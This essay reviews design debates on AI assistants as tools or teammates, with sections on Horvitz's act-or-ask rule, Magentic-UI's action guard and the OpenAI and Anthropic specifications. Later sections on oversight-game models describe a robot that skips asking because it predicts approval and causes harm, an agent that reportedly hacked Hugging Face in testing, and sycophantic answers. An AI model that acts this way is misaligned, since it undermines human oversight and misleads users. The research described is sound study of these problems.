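
The most durable argument against calling the assistant a teammate concerns responsibility. Shneiderman argues that computers are not liable or accountable under any legal system, and he expects this to remain true. He thinks the right words help people remember it. He notes that the US Air Force renamed its drones from "unmanned vehicles" to "remotely piloted vehicles" to make clear who was responsible. Many of the pilots work at a base in Nevada, yet they suffer psychological trauma like that of pilots in war zones.

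The Air Force example shows what a name can express, but it is weak evidence that names change behaviour, because the pilots would have been responsible for their missions under either name. A partner in a law firm is responsible for the letters her trainee drafts, and she can call the trainee a colleague without forgetting this. The argument from responsibility gives designers a good reason to show which person approved an action, but it does not prove that the word "teammate" makes people careless.

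Shneiderman's next reason is that computers have different strengths from people, including huge databases, superhuman sensors and displays packed with information. Designers who make computers imitate people may waste these strengths. One rescue robot team had the robot interpret its own video and send the operators text messages about what it was "seeing". The video itself would have given them more detail faster.

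This reason is weaker for assistants built on language models than for robots. Such a model learned from human writing, so conversation is one of the things it does best, and a chat window makes use of that strength. But the reason still holds for work that isn't conversation. A lawyer who wants to know how a liability clause compares with those in her last 300 contracts will learn more from a sortable table than from a paragraph that calls the clause "fairly standard".

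Finally, Shneiderman argues that people gain confidence from mastering a tool. He calls this confidence self-efficacy, the belief that one can do what one sets out to do. In The Next Web (2022), he promises users "the rewarding sense of mastery and accomplishment". The Mercury astronauts rejected early designs for a windowless capsule because they wanted to see where they were going if they had to steer it back to Earth by hand.

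Astronauts and surgeons chose work that takes years to master and take pride in it, but a tenant who needs one letter to his landlord may not want to master a skill. For him, the better argument for a tool rather than a teammate is that he can see what the letter commits him to before he sends it.

### The case for a teammate

Researchers on human–AI teaming start from the fact that work is interdependent. Suppose a lawyer and an assistant are preparing a claim with five parts, and at noon the lawyer settles one part by telephone. If the assistant cannot learn of this, it will spend the afternoon drafting arguments that nobody needs. If it keeps a shared plan up to date, it can drop that part, notice that the settlement changes the sum in dispute, and have the new figures ready before she asks. A tool that waits for commands would leave all this coordination to her.

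In human teams, psychologists explain such coordination by a shared mental model, the overlap between the members' understanding of their work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* reports that decades of research link better shared models to better team performance, and divides the model into four parts:

- The task: what the goal is and which steps lead to it.
- The equipment: how the system works and where it is unreliable.
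- The team: what the person and the AI are each good at.
- The interaction: who does what, and when one should interrupt the other.

On this account, the user and the system build the model together over time. The system explains its reasoning, the user corrects it, and each correction changes both how the system behaves and what the user expects of it. The lawyer might learn that the assistant often misreads handwritten amendments, and the assistant might store her rule that only she writes about costs.

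Most of the evidence for shared mental models comes from teams of people, and it is uncertain how well it applies to teams that include an AI assistant. A human colleague already understands things about offices, clients and embarrassment that nobody had to write down. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues listed ten challenges that a machine would have to meet to be as effective as a human teammate. These include being predictable, controllable and able to negotiate goals with people.

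The first two are also Shneiderman's requirements for a good tool. He rejects the idea, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues (2014), that computers can be "co-active partners". But an on-screen shared plan that the lawyer can edit would satisfy both sides. They disagree about negotiation. A teammate might object to the lawyer's goal and propose a different one. Shneiderman's equipment can warn her or block a dangerous action, but she decides the goal.

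### The experiment at Procter & Gamble

The best-known evidence for AI as a teammate comes from a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The original working paper covers 776 participants, and the later journal version covers 791. All were experienced professionals who spent a full working day developing a new solution to a real problem in their own business unit. The best proposals would go to the unit's leaders, which gave participants a reason to try hard.

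The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side, as the company's projects do. Several independent evaluators then judged the proposals, with no time limit.

Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it. Orrell reports in *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI* that the working paper found an improvement of 0.37 standard deviations for individuals. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average proposal by an individual with AI would have beaten about 64% of those by individuals without it.

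Without AI, the researchers and engineers leaned towards technical solutions and the commercial staff towards commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. People who used AI reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones than people who worked alone without it. The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* concludes that AI reproduces some of the benefits of human collaboration.

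In Fortune (2025), an executive fellow of the Harvard institute that led the study went further and took the results to suggest that AI "doesn't just assist but actively participates" in collaboration.

The experiment is much better evidence that the AI was useful than that it was a teammate. It compared people who had AI with people who did not. To test the teammate metaphor, the researchers would have needed to give everyone the same AI and present it to some as a colleague and to others as a tool. Tools have also long let one person match the output of two. One person with a bulldozer, which Shneiderman counts among his supertools, can move more earth than a crew with shovels.

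The spread of expertise is stronger evidence that the AI was a teammate, since sharing knowledge across departments is a main reason for having teams. A reference book can also give a marketing specialist access to chemistry, but it does not apply the chemistry to her particular shampoo. What the AI did was closer to the work of a colleague from the laboratory. The emotional results also suggest this, and the researchers attribute them to the AI's conversational interface. But no group used the same AI through a different interface, so the pleasure may have come from making faster progress on a hard problem.

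The answer depends largely on what "teammate" means. The researchers define it by the benefits a team provides, which are performance, shared expertise and social contact, and the AI partly meets that definition. Shneiderman defines a teammate by what it can be held responsible for. A colleague from the laboratory can refuse to put her name to a proposal and will have to explain herself if the product fails. The experiment did not measure this kind of responsibility.

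*The Cybernetic Teammate* also did not test the teaming researchers' main claim, that a person and a system get better together as they adapt to each other, because one day is too short for that. Its most useful result for a designer may be that the AI helped mainly through better ideas at the start. The AI did not make people more accurate at choosing among those ideas, so human judgement still mattered when they decided. The paper also cites a laboratory study in which teams performed worse overall with an AI that was better than people at the task, because trust and coordination suffered.

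### The exchange between Shneiderman and Shah

In March 2026 Shneiderman gave a keynote on supertools at a conference on information retrieval in Seattle. The chairs, Chirag Shah of the University of Washington and Ryen White of Microsoft, had written together about the future of AI agents. In *Report on the 11th ACM SIGIR Conference on Human Information Interaction*, Shah and White (2026) summarise Shneiderman's message as a warning that generative AI could embed irresponsibility at scale unless designers make it comprehensible and controllable.

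Shah had already criticised the teammate metaphor three months earlier, when he and Lynda Tamine argued that the phrase "human-AI collaboration" misrepresents what happens when people look for information with AI, and obscures who is accountable and who does the work. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his Google group, quotes the letters he and Shah exchanged before the conference. Shneiderman wrote that people have goals and intentions, while any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He blamed the word "agent" for many of the misconceptions Shah had described.

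Shah agreed that AI is by nature a tool, but thought that "just a tool" understates the practical stakes. He wrote that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn, and shift the credit for knowledge in a way that hides who is accountable. He attributed all three effects to AI systems being deployed as if they had agency. He added that "supertool" captured this well and that he wished he had used the term.

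His point about credit is easy to see in a law firm. A lawyer signs an opinion whose central argument came from an AI assistant. Her client believes she worked out the argument herself, and after a few weeks she may believe so too. If the argument fails in court, it may be hard to establish whether anyone judged it sound.

Comparing AI to a hammer suits Shah's argument, because other tools have some of the effects he describes. Search engines and satellite navigation also affect what people learn and what they think they know. His three effects therefore do not exclude AI from the category of tools, but they do show that calling it a tool settles very little. A company could call its assistant a tool and still sell something that leaves users overconfident.

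In the same message, Shneiderman mentions a study that supports Shah's concern. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that people who received sycophantic answers, which flatter and agree with the user, became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. They also rated those answers higher in quality. Shneiderman, whose case for tools rests on clear responsibility, was particularly interested in the finding that flattery made people less willing to accept responsibility. The assistant's manner had this effect even though people kept every formal power to decide.

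Shah proposed a design competition as the next step, instead of another theoretical paper. The winner would be a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window.

### A persona or a control panel

In his keynote, Shneiderman argued that users should still begin with a request in ordinary language, but that a compact control panel should appear with it to remind them of other possibilities. They could then refine the result by editing the request or by using buttons, menus and sliders. His principle is recognition over recall, meaning that people find it easier to pick an option they can see than to remember that it exists. He said that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, but that most users don't know about them and so are unlikely to ask for them.

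Shneiderman's mock-up for ChatGPT displays some of the goals, styles, tones and formats a user might choose. The AI still sets defaults, adjusts them to the context and recommends options. But the design doesn't suggest that someone is on the other side of the screen, which he believes will make users more confident and clearer about their own responsibility.

For the client who wants to leave his flat early, a chat persona might read the lease and reply, "I've looked through everything and I think you're fine to leave in March." The alternative design might show the notice period with a link to the clause, the earliest date he can leave, and a statement that the system has not checked any later letters from the landlord. It would also have controls for the reply's purpose, its tone and the documents it may draw on. The persona's answer is friendlier and quicker to read, but the client can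 check the alternative against the lease rather than having to trust a judgement.

The "I" and the missing controls are separate features, however. An assistant with a persona can still link each statement to a clause, and removing the persona doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a panel can also display the wrong date. Shneiderman's proposal changes both features at once, so if his version did better in a trial, nobody would know whether the visible options or the missing pronoun was responsible. He expects such interfaces to lead people to take on more ambitious tasks, but he reports no test of this.

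He drew his examples of good panels from restaurant bookings, airlines, hotels and online shopping. These tasks involve a few known details, such as date, price and number of people. Legal work is less predictable, and no menu will include "do not hint that we might settle", so the text box has to stay.

Tone and format also matter little in a consequential decision. The most important settings are those that determine what the answer is based on. The abstract of his keynote, published by the conference (CHIIR, 2026), does recommend letting users control the scope of a search, such as by limiting it to their own documents or to a certain period. A panel built around such limits would be more useful to a lawyer than a choice of 25 styles.

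After the conference, White wrote to Shneiderman that questions of control become especially interesting as AI takes on long, complex tasks and as new mechanisms coordinate several agents. A panel that shapes a request at the start works well for a single answer, but a user whose agent has been working for three hours needs something more like the control centre.

### Microsoft's superintelligence and its companion

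Companies often use both metaphors. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". In *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, Suleyman (2025) defines this as advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned and "firmly in service to humanity". He wants it to amplify human potential rather than replace it, which is very close to Shneiderman's language.

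Microsoft presents Copilot, its assistant for the general public, as an "AI companion". The product's name also fits the idea of a teammate, since a copilot is a trained crew member who can take over the aircraft.

The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other. Suleyman's is about who has power over the system, while "companion" is about how the user is meant to feel about it, so a companion could be perfectly obedient. But people do not usually inspect a companion's work or look for its settings, and they may find it awkward to overrule one. Lionel Robert, a University of Michigan researcher whom Shneiderman cites, warns that emotional attachment to human-like robots can lead people to misuse them and expect them to take responsibility.

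In his announcement, Suleyman promises to keep "humans" in control but does not explain how they would exercise that control. "Humans" could also mean Microsoft, a government or the person using the system. Shneiderman's supertool is more specific, because the person in control is the one using it.

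## When should an assistant act, ask or leave the decision to the person?

If a user had to make every decision herself to stay in control, the assistant would save her no work. In 1999, two years after the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a rule for dividing up the decisions. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* argued that researchers did not have to choose between direct manipulation and agents. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step, so the program needs a way to judge when to act.

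Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something because of it. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half not. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked her whether she wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save.

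### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, given what the assistant has observed. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of acting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Each gives a straight line when plotted against p, and the assistant should choose the option whose line is highest at its current estimate of p.

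To find where two lines cross, compare a bolder option with a more cautious one. Let G be what the user gains from the bolder option if she wants the action, and L what she loses from it if she does not. The bolder option is better when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as:

p > L / (G + L)

Suppose that an email mentions lunch on Thursday, and the assistant could add it to the calendar. These are plausible utilities:

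| | She wants the entry | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the entry | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

An unwanted entry is a nuisance because she has to delete it. A question takes a little of her attention whether or not she wants the entry. If the assistant asks instead of staying silent, she gains 0.5 when she wants the entry and loses 0.2 when she does not, so asking is better when p is above 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. If it acts instead of asking, she gains 0.1 when she wants the entry and loses 0.5 when she does not, so acting is better when p is above 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The assistant should therefore stay silent when p is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.83, and add the entry when it is higher.

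An assistant that could not ask would act whenever p exceeded 0.54. Being able to ask means that it acts in fewer cases and can raise possibilities it would otherwise have ignored.

The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Suppose she is in a court hearing, where any question is a serious distraction, so asking is worth only 0.6 if she wants the entry and 0.5 if she does not. Then asking is never the best option, and the assistant should go back to the single threshold of 0.54. Horvitz measured users' attention and found that they spent longer on long emails before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut timed its offers accordingly. If a user ignored a question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

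LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them with their own or set the two thresholds directly. They could therefore control how readily the program intervened without supervising each decision.

### A payment instead of a lunch

Now suppose the email contains an invoice, and the assistant could pay it by an irreversible transfer. Every number in the table stays the same except the utility of the unwanted action, which falls from 0.3 to −20. (Horvitz's utilities ran from 0 to 1, but the thresholds depend only on the ratio of G to L, so a wider scale is still valid.) The threshold between silence and asking is still 0.29. The threshold between asking and acting rises to 20.8 / 20.9, so the assistant should pay without asking only if p is above about 0.995.

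At 95% confidence, the assistant should add the lunch to the calendar, because adding it is worth 0.965 and asking is worth 0.895. At the same confidence, it should ask before paying the invoice, because paying without asking is worth −0.05. Even if better prediction raised its confidence to 99%, it should still ask, because paying would be worth 0.79 and asking about 0.90.

Being able to undo the payment helps much more. If the bank held each transfer for an hour and let the user cancel it, an unwanted payment might be worth 0 instead of −20, and the threshold would drop to 0.89. Who should act therefore depends more on reversibility and stakes than on confidence. The delay only helps if the user is likely to notice the payment within the hour, which is why Shneiderman's demand for reversible actions should be met together with his demand for visible feedback.

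High stakes can also be a reason for a cautious assistant to ask. If the email sets a court deadline, and failing to record it would be worth −20, the assistant should ask whenever p exceeds roughly 1%.

### What the rule leaves out

Horvitz's utilities measure what an outcome is worth to the user. If a landlord probably wants his assistant to keep a departing tenant's deposit, that probability is a reason to keep it under Horvitz's rule. A designer could include the tenant's loss in the utilities, but someone would have to decide how much it counts against the landlord's gain. If the assistant decides, it takes over a moral judgement that the landlord should answer for.

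The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that the user wants nine in ten of the actions the assistant rates at 90%. Calibration is hardest to check where an error would do the most harm. It is easy enough to check for lunches, but for the payment, a threshold of 0.995 allows about one unwanted transfer in 200, so a designer would need a record of thousands of payments to know whether the assistant meets it. An assistant that reports 99.6% but is right only 95% of the time will pay invoices when it should ask.

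*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes some newer methods that try to deal with this by comparing the agent's confidence in its answer with a threshold, and others that compute the expected utility of a clarifying question with an explicit penalty for asking, much as Horvitz did. Another group uses a set of things the user might plausibly mean, calibrated on earlier data, to decide when the agent needs help. If "pay Martin" could refer to either of two suppliers, the agent can ask which one without first estimating a precise probability for each.

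In the worked example, every question imposes the same small burden. But a fortieth question in one morning is a greater burden than the first, partly because of approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many prompts. Participants in Shome and colleagues' study found the amount of communication from their agents overwhelming, even though they were using only one agent at a time.

When several agents share one person, her answer to one of them delays all the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this queue and shows that adding a task can reverse which of two earlier questions she should answer first. It also finds that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses her attention, because an agent that can do other work after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself, should ask more often than one that cannot. Withdrawal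 still lowers the total loss. The model assumes that she is available at random moments and answers at most one question at a time. In practice, people tend to answer several questions in one sitting, so agents should have their questions ready when the person sits down to answer.

The hardest omission to repair is that the rule makes no exception for decisions that a person should make however sure the assistant is of their choice. Suppose that a law firm's client receives an offer to settle his claim, and the assistant, having read two years of his emails, is 99.9% sure that he will accept. If the utilities are the same as for the payment, the rule requires the assistant to accept for him. Even if the prediction is correct, the client has not made the decision. He may not yet have a preference to which p could refer, because people often work out what they want by considering an offer.

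A designer can handle such cases only by excluding them from the calculation. The firm would list the decisions that always go to a person, and the assistant would apply Horvitz's rule to the rest. The list has to come from law, professional duty or the user's own wishes, because the rule cannot generate it.

### Guidelines, plans and guards

Twenty years after LookOut, a Microsoft team that included Horvitz condensed more than 150 design recommendations into 18 guidelines. The recommendations had been scattered through different publications, and many overlapped, according to Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2019) reports that 49 design practitioners tested the guidelines against 20 popular products. It groups the guidelines by when they apply: when a person first encounters the system,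 during normal use, when the system is wrong, and over time.

One guideline is to make clear to new users how well the system does its tasks. A legal assistant might warn them that it often misses handwritten amendments. During use, the system should time its services to suit what the user is doing, as LookOut did by waiting until the user had read the email. When the system is unsure of the user's goal, it should ask or do less, as LookOut did by showing the whole week when it could not tell which day an email meant. Over time, the user should have global controls over what the system monitors and how it behaves.

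The 18 guidelines were written for recommendations, autocompletion and similar features, where a wrong result usually stays on the screen until the user dismisses or corrects it. None of them deals specifically with getting permission for an irreversible action, a gap that agents made important.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a short policy for interrupting an agent. Irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, always need approval. Actions that affect other people, cost a lot or are new to the agent deserve more scrutiny than local, cheap and routine ones, and the agent should ask when it is unsure what the user meant. Always requiring approval for irreversible actions amounts to raising Horvitz's upper threshold, the probability above which an assistant acts without asking, to 1. This is slightly less efficient, but the assistant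 no longer has to rely on a probability that nobody can check.

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype, shows how such a policy works in software (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The agent can browse the web, write code and handle files, but first it writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept it, and the agent starts only after she accepts. In the paper's example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent might plan to search Amazon. If she believes that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger, she can correct that step in a few seconds.

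Planning together moves the questions to the start, when the user is paying attention and can easily change the plan. If the agent later finds that the plan no longer works, it has to propose a new one and get her approval again. She can also pause it at any time and take over its browser, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus.

While working on a task, Magentic-UI treats requests for help and requests for permission differently. Its designers instructed the agent to do its best before asking the user for help, because they wanted to interrupt her as little as possible. They settled on the wording by trying the system out, and they acknowledge that they had no objective signal for when to interrupt. Requests for permission follow a stricter procedure, which they call an action guard. Developers label each type of action in advance as never, maybe or always irreversible. The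 agent can scroll a page without asking, but it needs approval to upload a file. Clicking a button is a "maybe", since the button could be labelled "next page" or "pay now", so a separate language model checks each click and decides whether the user needs to approve it.

The fixed labels are the most dependable part of this design because they do not rely on an estimate of what the user wants. The "maybe" category does rely on one. If the second model mistakes a payment button for a harmless one, the user never gets a prompt and has no reason to look for one. A bank or a law firm could reduce this risk by labelling the buttons on its own systems, but nobody can label every button on the web.

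Users seem to want something close to Magentic-UI's combination of early planning and rare interruptions. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand long projects to an AI, found that participants wanted a high degree of control without having to manage the AI constantly. It proposes that the person and the AI agree at the outset on when to check in, such as when an outline is finished or an unexpected ambiguity comes up. The AI could also gather the information the person needs for each decision. For example, if it is unclear whether a literature review should include preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), the AI could find out how many there are and what they would add, instead of just asking and waiting.

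Asking a person doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls such an exchange "notification rather than control". It recommends judging oversight by whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how much time and effort this takes, and whether things recover afterwards, none of which an approval button alone can show.

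### Agents that learn when to check in

Labels and written policies require someone to foresee the risky steps. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) examines whether an agent could learn to recognise them. In its model, an existing agent proposes an action at each step. A control layer around the agent chooses between "play", which carries out the action, and "ask". At the same time, the person chooses between "trust" and "oversee". If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person can replace the action or shut the agent down. In every other combination, the proposed action goes ahead.

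Both players receive the same reward. They lose a lot if an unsafe action goes through, and a little each time the agent asks or the person oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that, under conditions that a shared reward satisfies, the agent can never benefit from acting alone if doing so makes the person worse off. This is true almost by definition when the rewards are identical, as they more or less acknowledge. The practical question is whether a designer can write a reward that captures what the person cares about, and whether the two players can then learn to coordinate.

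They first tested this on a small grid. After an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, they put lava across the route. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The person in the simulation could recognise lava but did not know the way, so an intervention replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. At first both players intervened about half the time. By the end of training they did so at 28.2% of steps, and the agent reached the goal without touching the lava.

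The more realistic test used 144 scenarios involving tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. In one, a user asks the agent to give guests access to a house but doesn't say which guests or for how long. Overman and Bayati trained one language model to play the agent and another to play the person, then tested them on 30 scenarios not used in training. The agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. In the worst of the ten training runs, it asked at 19.3% of the safe steps.

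These are good results for selective asking, but the "human" was a language model that never got tired and had been trained alongside the agent. The researchers had decided which steps were risky and assigned each a probability and severity of harm. Whenever the agent asked and the simulated person oversaw the step, the outcome was safe. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to stop at the kinds of step its designers consider dangerous, but it didn't test whether a person would make a good decision there.

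The model also doesn't let the person override the agent once it chooses "play". Overman and Bayati did this deliberately, to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily in settings where forced intervention is too slow or costly. A product should not copy this design, because its users could intervene only when the agent offered them the chance, which is less control than Shneiderman's dishwasher gives its users.

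Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, extends the model to a case in which asking fails. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item off a high shelf. Its sensors have detected that a bracket is giving way, which the human operator cannot see. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposal is dangerous. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a dangerous one −840, so her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Stopping the robot is worth 0, so she would approve the retrieval if asked. She would intervene only if she thought the chance of danger was above about 34%. The robot can predict her approval, and asking would reduce the payoff, so it takes the item without asking, and the stack falls.

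The question fails because it gives the operator no new information, even though nobody is careless and she and the robot have the same goal. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would know to stop the retrieval when it asked. Tong applies the same reasoning to a chief executive who supervises a coding agent and cannot read the code. An assistant can avoid this problem by including the reason in its question. If it writes "The supplier has removed the cap on your liability. Shall I send the contract?", the lawyer learns why sending it might be a mistake, and is less likely to agree automatically than if it had asked only the second part.

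### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The companies that train the models behind most assistants have also written down when a model should act and when it should ask. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want users to make their own decisions. OpenAI's revision makes "human agency" one of five core values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which someone asks for help comparing job offers. The model may consider a preference she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her that assumption and lets her correct it. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude considers poor, Claude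 can voice its concern but should then fix the bug her way.

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep their assistants from asking too many clarifying questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects. Under the new version, the model should also check with the user when it expects that she would not endorse her own request on reflection, or when an opportunity comes up that she might want, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Anthropic's guidance for long tasks says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or to make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* recommends a similar approach on mathematical grounds.

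Anthropic treats destructive actions as the main exception, reasoning that a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. This is the same reasoning as in Horvitz's payment example, but without the numbers. OpenAI covers the issue in a principle on controlling and communicating side effects. The October revision made the guidance on authorisation clearer and moved the principle from the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly override it.

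Thezvi regrets that move, though the practical difference may be small, since users could already authorise a good deal. Human control is one argument for the move. If a lawyer tells her assistant to delete old drafts without asking, that is her decision to make. The argument is weaker when the side effects fall on someone who has not agreed to them.

The two documents differ more in style than in these recommendations. Thezvi contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Anthropic says that, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, it prefers cultivating good judgement in Claude to giving it strict rules. But OpenAI also relies on judgement. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's first value, faithfulness to human intent, requires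 the model to understand what people intend and value instead of just following instructions literally.

Here both companies depart from the view of the assistant as a tool. The pain pump's interlock blocks a dose once a fixed limit is reached, whether or not the patient would endorse another dose on reflection. A model that follows either document has to estimate what the person would endorse on reflection. This makes it more useful when instructions are incomplete, which they nearly always are, but also less predictable, and predictability is one of Shneiderman's main requirements.

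The intentions of the AI company and the developer count alongside the user's. OpenAI sets the outer limits for its models, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits developers set. Anthropic has a similar order, with itself first, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. A letting agency, for example, may already have decided what its chatbot will help a tenant with. Both companies also want their models to support human oversight and correction, but much of that oversight belongs to the company rather than the user.

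A written specification does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and CNA notes that OpenAI revised the document after disclosing that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing.

Models follow explicit rules about permission fairly well. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models from five families a standing policy and a task, and let them either act or ask. They acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. Some models made the opposite mistake and asked for approval the user had already given. When a model had to ask, its accuracy fell by about 11 to 25 percentage points if permission was absent and by 12 to 29 if information was missing, depending on the scoring.

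Two failures in 600, or one in 300, would be excellent for calendar entries but is uncomfortably close to the worked example's limit of one in 200 for irreversible payments. A company whose agents handle thousands of invoices would meet such failures regularly. If the payment system refuses any transfer without the user's confirmation, that safeguard works even when the model fails to ask. The model can then help with problems that a fixed rule can't detect, for example by telling the user before she confirms that the supplier's bank details changed last week.

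## How is the philosophy applied in professional tools?

Professional work has few obvious points at which a tool should stop and ask for confirmation. A bank can hold every transfer until a person confirms it, because the risky step is known in advance. But any line of a prescription or a court brief could cause harm, and nobody would use a tool that stopped at every line. Designers in medicine, law and science have found different ways to leave the decision with the professional, and some have worked much better than others.

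### AI Consult at Penda Health

AI Consult is a program in the electronic medical record at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised internship, and who treat people of all ages for nearly everything. The program checks what the officers type and warns them about likely mistakes, while they take the history, make the diagnosis and prescribe. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that she says she would have missed on any other day. She credits AI Consult, and a specialist later confirmed that the child had a heart defect.

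Penda first tried a version that gave advice only on request. The clinician pressed a button and chose what she wanted feedback on. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and in many cases ignored advice that was correct. The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 runs by itself. Whenever the clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

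- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or leave it.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before she can continue.

The red pop-up makes the clinician look at the warning, but it doesn't block the prescription as an interlock would. Once she has acknowledged the warning, she can change the prescription or leave it as it was.

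Much of the design work went into timing and thresholds. Penda's first idea was to check the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the treatment and found it uncomfortable to take it back, so Penda moved the check to when they leave a field on the screen. The designers added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear. They made missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but relaxed the standard for medical histories after the early version kept interrupting clinicians about details that Penda did not normally record.

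Between late January and mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, after a month's introduction, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They made about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

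These are large effects for a tool that only gives warnings, but they call for some caution. The physicians saw only the written record, so their ratings may reflect better notes as well as better care. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which supplies the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

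### Training, pressure and the freedom to disagree

The alerts changed very little in the first month. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place, which it called the "left in red" rate. The program also ran silently during visits by clinicians without the tool, so Penda could calculate their rate too. Both groups started at 35–40%. Treatment errors were about 4% lower with AI Consult that month, a difference that was not statistically significant.

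Penda then made the program faster and began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained what the tool was good and bad at, and managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Penda also asked clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient collected the medicine. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. Over the study, clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they were learning from it. Since Penda improved the software and the training at about the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed.

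Some of Penda's coaching is hard to reconcile with the autonomy its design promises clinicians. Penda sent each clinician her left-in-red rate and showed her how it compared with her peers' rates. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a visit may end in red because the clinician read the warning and deliberately rejected it. A clinician who rightly overrules the program therefore scores worse than one who wrongly follows it. She still makes the decision, but her employer has made following the warning more comfortable than rejecting it. A fairer score would count only the warnings that a senior colleague who reviewed the case later thought she should have followed.

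A later randomised trial included almost exactly that kind of review. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda between April and July 2025. Half the officers had AI Consult, and this time the researchers added no incentives to use it. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

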